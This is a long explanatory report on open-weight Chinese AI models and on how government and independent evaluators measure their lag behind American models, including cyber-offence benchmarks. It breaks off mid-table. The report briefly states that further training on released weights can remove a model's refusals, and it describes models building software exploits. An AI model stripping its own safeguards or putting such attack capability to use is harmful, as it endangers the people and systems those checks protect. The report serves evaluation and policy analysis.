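# What Open Chinese Model Weights Reveal About Chinese AI Capability

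## What released weights let an outsider do

Open weights are the trained numerical parameters of an AI model, which its developer has published so that anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention to the practice in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. Three other Chinese developers also publish the weights of strong models: Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI (GLM). The leading American companies mostly do not publish their weights. OpenAI and Google release some open-weight models but keep their most capable ones on their own servers, where customers can use them but not download them.

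A laboratory in London or Maryland can run a leading Chinese model on its own machines and examine it in ways that OpenAI and Anthropic let almost nobody examine the newest GPT or Claude. Such work has produced much of the public evidence on how capable Chinese AI is, how well it resists misuse and how it handles political subjects.

### What a release contains

Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that a large language model is essentially an enormous collection of numbers. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these numbers, called weights, until the model can predict text and eventually write it. The weights hold much of what the model has learned, so a copy of them is almost a copy of the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the download at 1.56 terabytes. This is a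 little over half a byte per parameter, which means that Moonshot distributes the weights in a compressed, low-precision form.

The weights come in a folder with other files needed to use them. Liu's *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905*, a user's copy of an earlier Kimi repository, contains 62 weight files, a licence, a configuration file, a template for laying out conversations and guides to running the model. The configuration file describes the network's structure. Qwen lists 92 layers for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, with 512 "experts", small sub-networks of which only eleven work on any one piece of text, so only 95 billion of the model's 2.4 trillion parameters are active at a time. A release also needs the right tokenizer, the component that cuts text into numbered pieces before the network processes it, because the model would produce gibberish without it.

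DeepSeek releases the weights of its V4 model under the MIT licence, which is short and very permissive. Separate terms apply to customers of its API, the interface through which outsiders send prompts to a model on the company's servers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* sets stricter terms. Anyone may run, alter and resell the model, but a business that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million in twelve months needs a separate agreement first. Very large commercial products must also display the Kimi K3 name. Neither condition prevents a government institute or a university from running tests.

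Most releases also include a technical report, and some include more. For Kimi K3, Moonshot published a report and parts of its infrastructure code, including tools for running AI agents (models that act through software) at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Developers usually withhold the training data, the full training code and the models they use only internally. K3's licence lists "training code" among the things it covers, but this only grants permission and doesn't prove that Moonshot published any. Because of what developers withhold, the computer scientist James Landay, whom Krywko interviewed, insists that open weight is not the same as open source, which he says should mean that outsiders have enough information to study how a model was made.

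The published weights can also differ from the commercial product. The open version of Qwen3.8-Max handles only text and always reasons at length before it answers. Alibaba's hosted version also accepts images, can skip the reasoning, and has built-in tools. An evaluator who downloads the weights is therefore testing the core of the product without some of its features.

### Four levels of access

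An outsider's access to a model can be divided into four levels, from reading what the developer has written to having the weights and the complete training records.

| | Developer's statements | API | Self-hosted weights | Weights and full training records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable tests | No | Until the host changes the model | Yes | Yes |
| Private test questions | No | Only by sending them to the developer | Yes | Yes |
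| Control of settings | No | Those the host offers | Yes | Yes |
| Further training | No | Only if the host sells it | Yes | Yes |
| White-box analysis | No | No | Yes | Yes, and findings can be traced to the data |

White-box analysis, in the last row, is the study of a model's parameters and internal activity.

Developers' own statements have some value because they are often detailed and an outsider with better access can check them, but developers pick the tests. Of the twelve coding benchmarks that Qwen reports for Qwen3.8-Max, four are Alibaba's own. On another, DeepSWE, the team ran the model with two harnesses (the software that lets a model use tools) and reported the higher score. The results a developer leaves out can matter more than those it publishes. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.2, it published no results on hacking ability, resistance to attack or safeguards, according to *Assessment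 of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

An API lets outsiders ask a model their own questions, but everything passes through the developer's machines. Evaluators keep some benchmarks private so that developers cannot train on the questions, and running such a benchmark through the developer's API reveals those questions to the developer. The host may also put filters around the model or switch to a new version between tests, and the evaluator may not be able to tell. API testing is still useful, and CAISI tests American models this way. With the developers' cooperation, it measured capabilities using versions that had the outer filters switched off and are not available to the public.

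A joint test of Kimi K3 shows some of the limits of working without the weights. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI evaluator, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. The institutes explain that the model's hosting setup restricted them to a selection of their cyber tests. Their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability rested on one benchmark of 41 tasks and had a wider margin of error than their estimates for the other models.

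Self-hosting, which means running downloaded weights on machines the evaluator controls, removes most of these obstacles. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without contacting Z.ai's API. It could then make and record every choice itself. It ran a version with the numbers rounded to eight bits, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to users. It followed Z.ai's recommended settings and used a Z.ai prompt on the mathematics tests. Without that prompt, scores fell by 5–10%. To check its setup, CAISI reran two public benchmarks and got Z.ai's published scores. Another laboratory with the same files could repeat all of this next year, even if Z.ai had changed its service.

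The weights also let an evaluator change the model. Further training can bring out abilities that prompting misses, or remove the model's refusals of dangerous requests. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone with the weights. This is a large part of why open releases worry governments, but it also lets a tester see what a model can do without its refusals. CAISI, however, tested GLM-5.2 with its trained-in refusals intact. Some of the safety research by UK AISI's Model Transparency team is also impossible without weights.

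Self-hosting also has drawbacks. According to Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, which many university groups can't afford. A self-hosted model also lacks any filters the developer adds to its own service. CAISI cautions that tests through an API may give different results, especially on security and safeguards. To learn what users of Z.ai's own service will encounter, an outsider has to test that service.

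The Chinese releases that matter here include the weights but not full training records, which would answer questions that weights alone leave open. With the training data, a researcher could search for benchmark questions and find out whether a high score reflects ability or memory. Someone who found a political slant in a model could look for the documents that caused it. America's AI Action Plan, a White House policy document from July 2025, makes the general point that academic research often depends on both the weights and the training data.

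### Who does the testing

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA archive copy, 2025) directs CAISI to study frontier Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish evaluations as appropriate. A later passage on national security calls more broadly for assessments of security flaws, possible backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, and of how capable and widely used those systems are.

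CAISI published its first large evaluation under the mandate on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, including some private tests built with universities and other federal agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". Readers may reasonably question how neutral an agency with such a mandate can be. Because DeepSeek's weights are open, they can download the same models and rerun the public benchmarks. They have to trust CAISI's results on the private ones, whose questions are withheld to keep them out of training data.

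UK AISI has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. It wants to know how long defenders have before abilities now found only in closed models appear in open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can't be recalled once released. It tested open-weight models internally through much of 2025 and published its first analysis of the gap between open and closed models in 2026, covering GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

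Companies test Chinese models too, often because they or their customers are thinking of using them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Graphistry and Semgrep each evaluated GLM-5.2 within about a week of its release. Cohere, a competing AI developer, has run one of Alibaba's smaller open Qwen models in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. Non-profit evaluators and university groups do similar work. Universities also supply many of the tests. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon wrote ExploitBench, the 41-task benchmark used in the Kimi K3 assessment, and CAISI drew another of its cyber benchmarks from a training platform at Arizona State University.

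### The models, and what they can stand for

Eight models carry most of the evidence.

| Model | Developer | Launch | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 6 November 2025 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 24 April 2026 (preview) | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June 2026 | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026 | Yes, from 27 July |
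| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 3 August 2026 | Yes, without some hosted features |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | August 2026 | Yes, after a delay |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | 16 November 2026 | No |

The DeepSeek V4 Pro released in April was a preview, as SemiAnalysis notes. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) gives 13 August as the date of the version that replaced it, so earlier tests, including CAISI's and UK AISI's, apply to the preview. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai chose to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max with a promise to publish the weights a week later. It was the first of Alibaba's top-tier Max models to have open weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reported that its successor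 was closed, though Alibaba plans to open smaller Qwen4 models.

Chinese developers publish only some of their models, and the question is what outsiders can infer from those models about Chinese AI as a whole.

If an evaluator downloads a Chinese model and it solves a task, it is fairly safe to infer that, by the release date, at least one Chinese company could build a model that solves that task. The published models therefore give a lower bound on Chinese capability. Tests also tend to underestimate models, since an evaluator may fail to get the best out of an unfamiliar one. UK AISI thinks its own setup slightly understates what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to tune them.

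It is much harder to tell how far the ceiling lies above that floor. There is a commercial argument that the two are close. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another of Krywko's interviewees, points out that American export controls have left Chinese laboratories short of advanced chips, and that a company without enough hardware to serve its own users gains by letting others host its model. Others will only host a model if it is good enough, which gives a company like Moonshot a reason to publish its best. Alibaba has its own cloud business, so it may have less reason to do so. Webster argues that Beijing could stop these releases if it wished, and infers that officials did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. If they did regard a model that way, it might never reach Hugging Face, and outsiders could not easily tell whether anyone had built it.

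## Government tests of capability on downloaded models

CAISI and UK AISI have both tried to measure that floor. They express it as a capability lag, the time between the release of a leading model and the release of a later model that performs equally well on the same tests. CAISI, whose tests range from school mathematics to hacking, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models in spring 2026. GLM-5.2 came out less than two months later, and CAISI's results for it imply a lag of about six months. UK AISI tested the same two models on hacking alone and put the lag at four to seven months.

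### How CAISI runs a test

CAISI described its procedure most fully for GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings. These settings control how much text the model can take in and write, how randomly it picks each word, and how long it reasons. CAISI used the longest reasoning setting.

To check its setup, CAISI reran two public benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and AIME 2026 (a mathematics competition for American high-school students). The match with Z.ai's scores also suggested that rounding the weights to eight bits had done little harm. For V4 Pro, CAISI reran only GPQA-Diamond. A match rules out a broken installation, but because both tests consist of short questions with short answers, it can't show that the model is at its best on a task with hundreds of steps.

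For such tasks, in which the model works as an agent, CAISI gives every model the same simple agent program, part of a testing toolkit called Inspect, and on most of these tests it limits spending by a count of weighted tokens. (Tokens are the pieces into which the tokenizer cuts text.) The count is

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input gets so little weight because an agent sends its whole growing transcript back to the model at every step, and the model has already processed most of it. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 500,000 distinct tokens, or 10 million counting repeats. Its weighted total is 515,000 tokens, made up of 200,000 for output, 115,000 for distinct input and 200,000 for total input. That is just over CAISI's limit for its main bug-fixing test and about half the limit for two harder tests.

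CAISI mixes public benchmarks with held-out ones, whose questions stay private. These five do most to separate the models or to show why they are hard to separate:

- **SWE-Bench Verified** (public) contains 489 real problems from 12 popular software projects. The model gets the code and a description of the fault, and has to fix it.
- **PortBench** (held-out, built by CAISI) gives the model a working command-line program to rewrite in another programming language. The score is the share of hidden test cases that the new version passes.
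- **ARC-AGI-2**, in its semi-private version (held-out), consists of abstract reasoning puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. "Semi-private" means that a few third parties may have seen them.
- **CTF-Archive-Diamond** (public) has 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program or system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.
- **ExploitBench** (public) gives the model a flawed version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, together with the patch that fixes the flaw. The model builds the most powerful attack it can. Sixteen markers record how far the attack gets, from a crash to running any code the attacker likes.

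The weights also let CAISI evaluate models quickly. It published its V4 Pro results on 1 May 2026, a week after DeepSeek released the preview. CAISI (2026) completed the GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and published it nine days later.

### How CAISI turns answers into a lag

A suite of benchmarks yields a row of percentages, and a plain average of them would mislead, because the tests differ in difficulty and not every model has taken every test. CAISI instead uses the simplest form of Item Response Theory (IRT), a statistical method from the study of human exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. From the record of which models solved which tasks, it estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together. The formula is

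p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and p is the probability that the model solves the task. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, p is one half. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so a given gain in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task.

CAISI then converts ability to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 1260 and V4 Pro scores 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. If V4 Pro solves a harder task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61% of the time. Easy tests show little of the gap, because on a task that V4 Pro already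 solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 can't do better than 100% and should lead by only about nine percentage points.

To convert a gap in points into a lag in months, CAISI plots each model's score against its release date. It fits one straight line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones, counting a model as leading if it beat every earlier model from its country. The lag is the horizontal distance on this chart, which shows how much earlier American models reached the same score. Using results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier.

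Random error in the scores matters little here. CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of error of 28 points either way. American models gained about 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so 28 points is about two weeks of progress at that rate.

The formula's more important assumption is that each model has a single ability across all domains, so it rates a model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking as somewhere in between. CAISI says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI also fits hacking scores separately, which avoids the problem for that domain.

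### The 2025 results

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation covered three DeepSeek models: R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. Thirteen of the 19 benchmarks measured performance. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost all of these, and in software engineering and hacking it solved over 20% more tasks. In December CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking and published its scores beside those of the earlier models. The table gives some of the scores as percentages. CVE-Bench and Cybench test hacking, MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge and OTIS-AIME tests mathematics. OpenAI's gpt-oss is an open-weight model.

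| Test | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | gpt-oss | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 42.2 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| Cybench | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 49.5 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 42.6 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 85.5 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| GPQA | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 71.2 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
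| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 | 72.9 | 66.7 | 91.9 |

DeepSeek more than doubled its score on SWE-Bench Verified between R1 and V3.1, which came out about seven months apart. The Chinese models were already close to the American ones in general knowledge but were some way behind in hacking. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved nearly three quarters of the tasks and V3.1 solved 40%.

CAISI judged K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Most of the scores fit that judgment, except on CVE-Bench, where K2 Thinking scored 14 points higher than V3.1. K2 Thinking scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on a set of problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, 93.1% against 91.8%. More broadly, CAISI judged that several Chinese companies could now build models at the open-weight frontier, whereas a year earlier DeepSeek had stood out.

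### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

By spring 2026 the developers' own figures suggested that the gap had almost closed. DeepSeek's technical report placed V4 Pro about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both about two months old. CAISI's tests placed it near GPT-5, which made the lag six months longer than in DeepSeek's report. The scores below, again in per cent, show where most of the difference came from. They include GLM-5.2 and a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini.

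| Test | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (held-out) | 44 | 42 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 46 | no score | no score | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 (partly estimated) | 39 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 74 | 75 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 91 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 99 | 90 | 92 | 100 |

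V4 Pro scored one point below Opus 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond and five points above it on OTIS-AIME. It trailed by 16 points on PortBench, 17 on ARC-AGI-2 and 14 on CTF-Archive, none of which DeepSeek's technical report had included. The CTF-Archive figure is less certain than the others because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the challenges and estimated the full score using item response theory.

V4 Pro did badly on both held-out tests, but CAISI's table gives some reason to doubt that DeepSeek had trained on the public ones. GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same profile, with 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, although OpenAI's training data could have the same problem. V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive, which is public. A more ordinary explanation is that PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive are harder. Models still have room to improve on them, so these tests separate models that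 score similarly on easier ones.

Z.ai made a similar claim for GLM-5.2, placing its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found that it scored well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and its hacking ability was close to that of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Judging by those release dates, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking.

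Chinese developers may not really have gained two months on American ones between April and June. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored the same within the margin of error. CAISI also dropped ARC-AGI-2 from the suite for the GLM-5.2 evaluation and added ExploitBench, for which it has no V4 Pro score, so some of the improvement could come from the different tests.

ExploitBench also shows that a four-month lag can mean a large gap in capability. GLM-5.2 captured 21% of the available markers, GPT-5.5 captured 41%, and Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful hacking model that Anthropic had given only to selected partners in April, captured 57%. By contrast, CAISI's three mathematics tests can no longer rank the best models. GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99% on each and beat Mythos Preview on one of them, by less than the margin of error.

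### The British measurement

UK AISI published its study of hacking ability in July 2026. Its narrow tasks each test a particular skill, such as finding flaws in websites or working out what a compiled program does. UK AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks to compare new models with old ones. Someone with a technical background but little security experience can usually solve 18 of the 70. Another 25 require one to three years of experience, 19 require three to ten years, and the last 8 are for experts. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

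At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When UK AISI repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens for each, the Chinese models still matched the same American ones.

The second kind of test is a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps across about 20 machines. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older than V4 Pro and was not the best hacking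 model even when it was new. On this network, V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the best models, outside the range in UK AISI's headline.

UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence, partly because it has few such networks. A stalled run is also hard to interpret, because the model may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing in a long task. The network has no defenders either, so the result is more useful for comparing models than for judging what they could do to a well-run company.

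UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The narrowing looks real on the 70 tasks, which UK AISI chose to allow comparison over time, but the new range is based on only two models.

Set beside CAISI's figures, the British ones disagree less than eight months and "four to seven" suggest.

| Evaluator and test | Chinese model | Closest American match | Lag |
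|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, five domains | V4 Pro | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| CAISI, all domains tested | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| UK AISI, 70 narrow tasks | V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI, 70 narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network | V4 Pro | below Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

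The eight-month figure covers V4 Pro's ability across five domains, including abstract reasoning, where it was weak. When CAISI looked only at GLM-5.2's hacking ability, it matched the model to the same American model as UK AISI did, though the two institutes used different tasks. This agreement is probably the best evidence that either institute is measuring something real, although they work together and share some methods.

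The choice of comparison models also affects the lag. UK AISI looks for an American model with a similar score, so the lags it can report are limited by when American models were released. CAISI reduces this problem by drawing trend lines through many models. Both methods measure the lag against past models. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen, so a model that matches the best of February can be four months behind and still be much worse at hacking than those two. UK AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

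A lag measured in months also doesn't account for price. UK AISI estimates that one full run on the simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised rates. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. Repeated runs help on tasks the model sometimes solves, but they would do little if it stalls at the same step every time.

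### GLM-5.3 and the tests since August 2026

Z.ai's next model suggested that at least part of the jump was achievable. The release of GLM-5.3's weights was delayed by two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai states that it kept GLM-5.2's base model and got every improvement from post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model to use tools and carry out long tasks. Hacking ability grew faster than the company expected, and scores on benchmarks for building attacks more than doubled.

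CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Anthropic, reports that CAISI found the model to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute followed on 30 October with tests of the model's ability to write attack code. That ability was more than double GLM-5.2's, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The government test supported the developer's claim.

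The same CAISI finding appears in a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committees conclude that Chinese models no longer stay safely six months behind in critical areas, especially hacking. CAISI's ranking doesn't support that conclusion, because it compares GLM-5.3 with other open-weight models, not with the best closed ones. The committees' better evidence is Anthropic's analysis, in which GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview had done five months earlier.

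However, building such attacks at all is easier than building them as reliably as Mythos Preview does, and capability lag depends on that reliability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, still finds a lag of more than six months for GLM-5.3. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, which is a reason to want the government results as well as Anthropic's own.

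### Doubts about the results

CAISI's conclusion about V4 Pro depends heavily on its choice of tests. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the six benchmarks in CAISI's table other than PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive. A sceptic could suspect CAISI of seeking out tests that a Chinese model would fail, but CAISI says it committed to the suite in advance and did not select benchmarks by their results.

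If CAISI committed to its suite in advance, the suite is better evidence than a list of tests a developer chose for a product launch. But a suite chosen in advance can still be unbalanced. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning, so it may have counted for as much as the three mathematics tests together. A laboratory that wants a model for mathematics or science questions could weight the same scores differently and find V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6. For someone who wants an agent to write large programs, the eight-month estimate may understate the gap.

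Outsiders have to take CAISI's held-out scores on trust, and CAISI protected the questions unevenly. Z.ai and DeepSeek never saw a PortBench task, but the tasks left CAISI's machines when it tested American models through cloud services. Nothing suggests that an American company trained on them, but this weaker protection would matter more if CAISI used the same private test for years.

Another problem is that a government was grading its rival's products. In presenting the September 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Lutnick also described DeepSeek as "trailing far behind" and said the results showed why relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The hacking scores support the first claim, but the other scores support it less strongly. V3.1 lost to GPT-5 on all eight of the tests that CAISI later republished, though by less than one point on MMLU-Pro. It beat Claude Opus 4 on three of the eight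 and gpt-oss, the American model that users could also download, on six. No capability score could establish that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, because a buyer might be just as dependent on a foreign model that came first in every test.

CAISI has also published results that don't fit that message. In September 2025 it found that one American model could match V3.1's performance for 35% less on average. Seven months later it found that V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model close to it in both ability and price. Lutnick cited CAISI's work as evidence that Chinese AI was weak, while the House committees cited it as evidence that Chinese AI was dangerously strong. Chinese models improved a great deal in the year between the two statements, but CAISI's tables are a more reliable guide to how much than either statement.

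The hardest doubt to settle is about elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. CAISI runs every model in the same plain agent program, which is fair in one sense, but a program that suits GPT-5.5 may not suit GLM-5.2. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, agent program and token limits. Scores for the same weights can also differ between reports. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Six days after that report came out, UK AISI and CAISI scored it at 24% in their joint assessment of Kimi K3.

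UK AISI may be right that its tests understated open-weight models only slightly as far as prompts and tools go, but further training can make a larger difference. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 only two months after GLM-5.2, using the same base model, and its scores at building attacks more than doubled. The July tests measured GLM-5.2 as released, so they could not have shown how much hacking ability more training would add to the same base.

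## Independent measurements and what the files themselves show

Research groups, companies and bloggers outside government also estimate the gap between Chinese and American models. Their estimates for 2026 range from about three to about seven months, and much of the variation comes from how they measure the gap.

### Counting the months

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

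Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. In data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared open-weight and closed models from all countries and found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Epoch's October 2025 estimate was three months. The best open-weight models of early 2026 were Chinese, so this is nearly a comparison of China with the United States, but it leaves out any better model that a Chinese company kept closed.

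Edwards and Emberson also put the average gap at eight points. At 14 points a year, that is about seven months of progress, which doesn't seem to match a four-month lag. Part of the explanation is that scores rise in jumps as new models are released. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and GPT-5 had scored 150 more than eight months earlier, so K2.6's lag is somewhere between the two. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways to measure the lag. Counting from the next frontier model above the trailing model understates it, and counting from the one below overstates it. The third way, which scaling01 prefers, is to compare trend lines, as CAISI does.

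This removes much of the apparent conflict with CAISI's eight-month figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI matched V4 Pro to GPT-5, and Epoch places K2.6, released four days earlier, only slightly above GPT-5. The two groups therefore rated Chinese models similarly that spring.

Epoch's scores are also uncertain. Its range for K2.6 is 148 to 159 points, a spread equal to over nine months of progress at the recent rate. Much of that error is probably common to all recent models, which would make the gap between two of them more certain than either score.

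The newest estimate of the lag is also among the shortest. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December he put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, 177 days behind. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives the same figures and links them to the Progress Index, a scale launched in late October. Moonshot presented K3.1 Pro on 23 October and posted the weights on 4 November, so the choice of release date alone can change the estimate by 12 days.

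Three months is close to some Chinese experts' estimates. Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, told China Daily that the gap had been two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months. Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking, about twice as long, so a short general lag doesn't imply a short one in every field.

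Gaps in points are harder to follow over time because the reported scores for the same model change. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes an Intelligence Index that many news reports quote. In September, Cross (2026), in *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index*, reported a score of 57 for K3, three points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Five weeks later, Schock (2026), in *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*, reported 44 for K3 and 55 for the new K3.1 Pro, which was three points below Claude Opus 5.5. By December, EconoTimes put K3.1 Pro at 46 to 47, about 11 or 12 points behind the leaders.

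New American models can widen the gap, but they can't explain why Kimi K3's own score fell by 13 points. Presumably Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index, or the articles report scores for different settings of the same model. Either way, comparing the September and December gaps reveals very little about Chinese progress.

There are good reasons to change the tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark suits models from a particular era, so no single set can measure all models.

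High scores can also come from training aimed at the tests. In *Import AI 465*, Clark suspects this of Kimi K3. He found the model brittle in a way that suggested it had been tuned to benchmarks at the expense of general ability. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, a competitor, and he gives only his impression, without measurements. But his suspicion would be hard to disprove with an index built mostly from public benchmarks, so held-out tests such as CAISI's are a better check.

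| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
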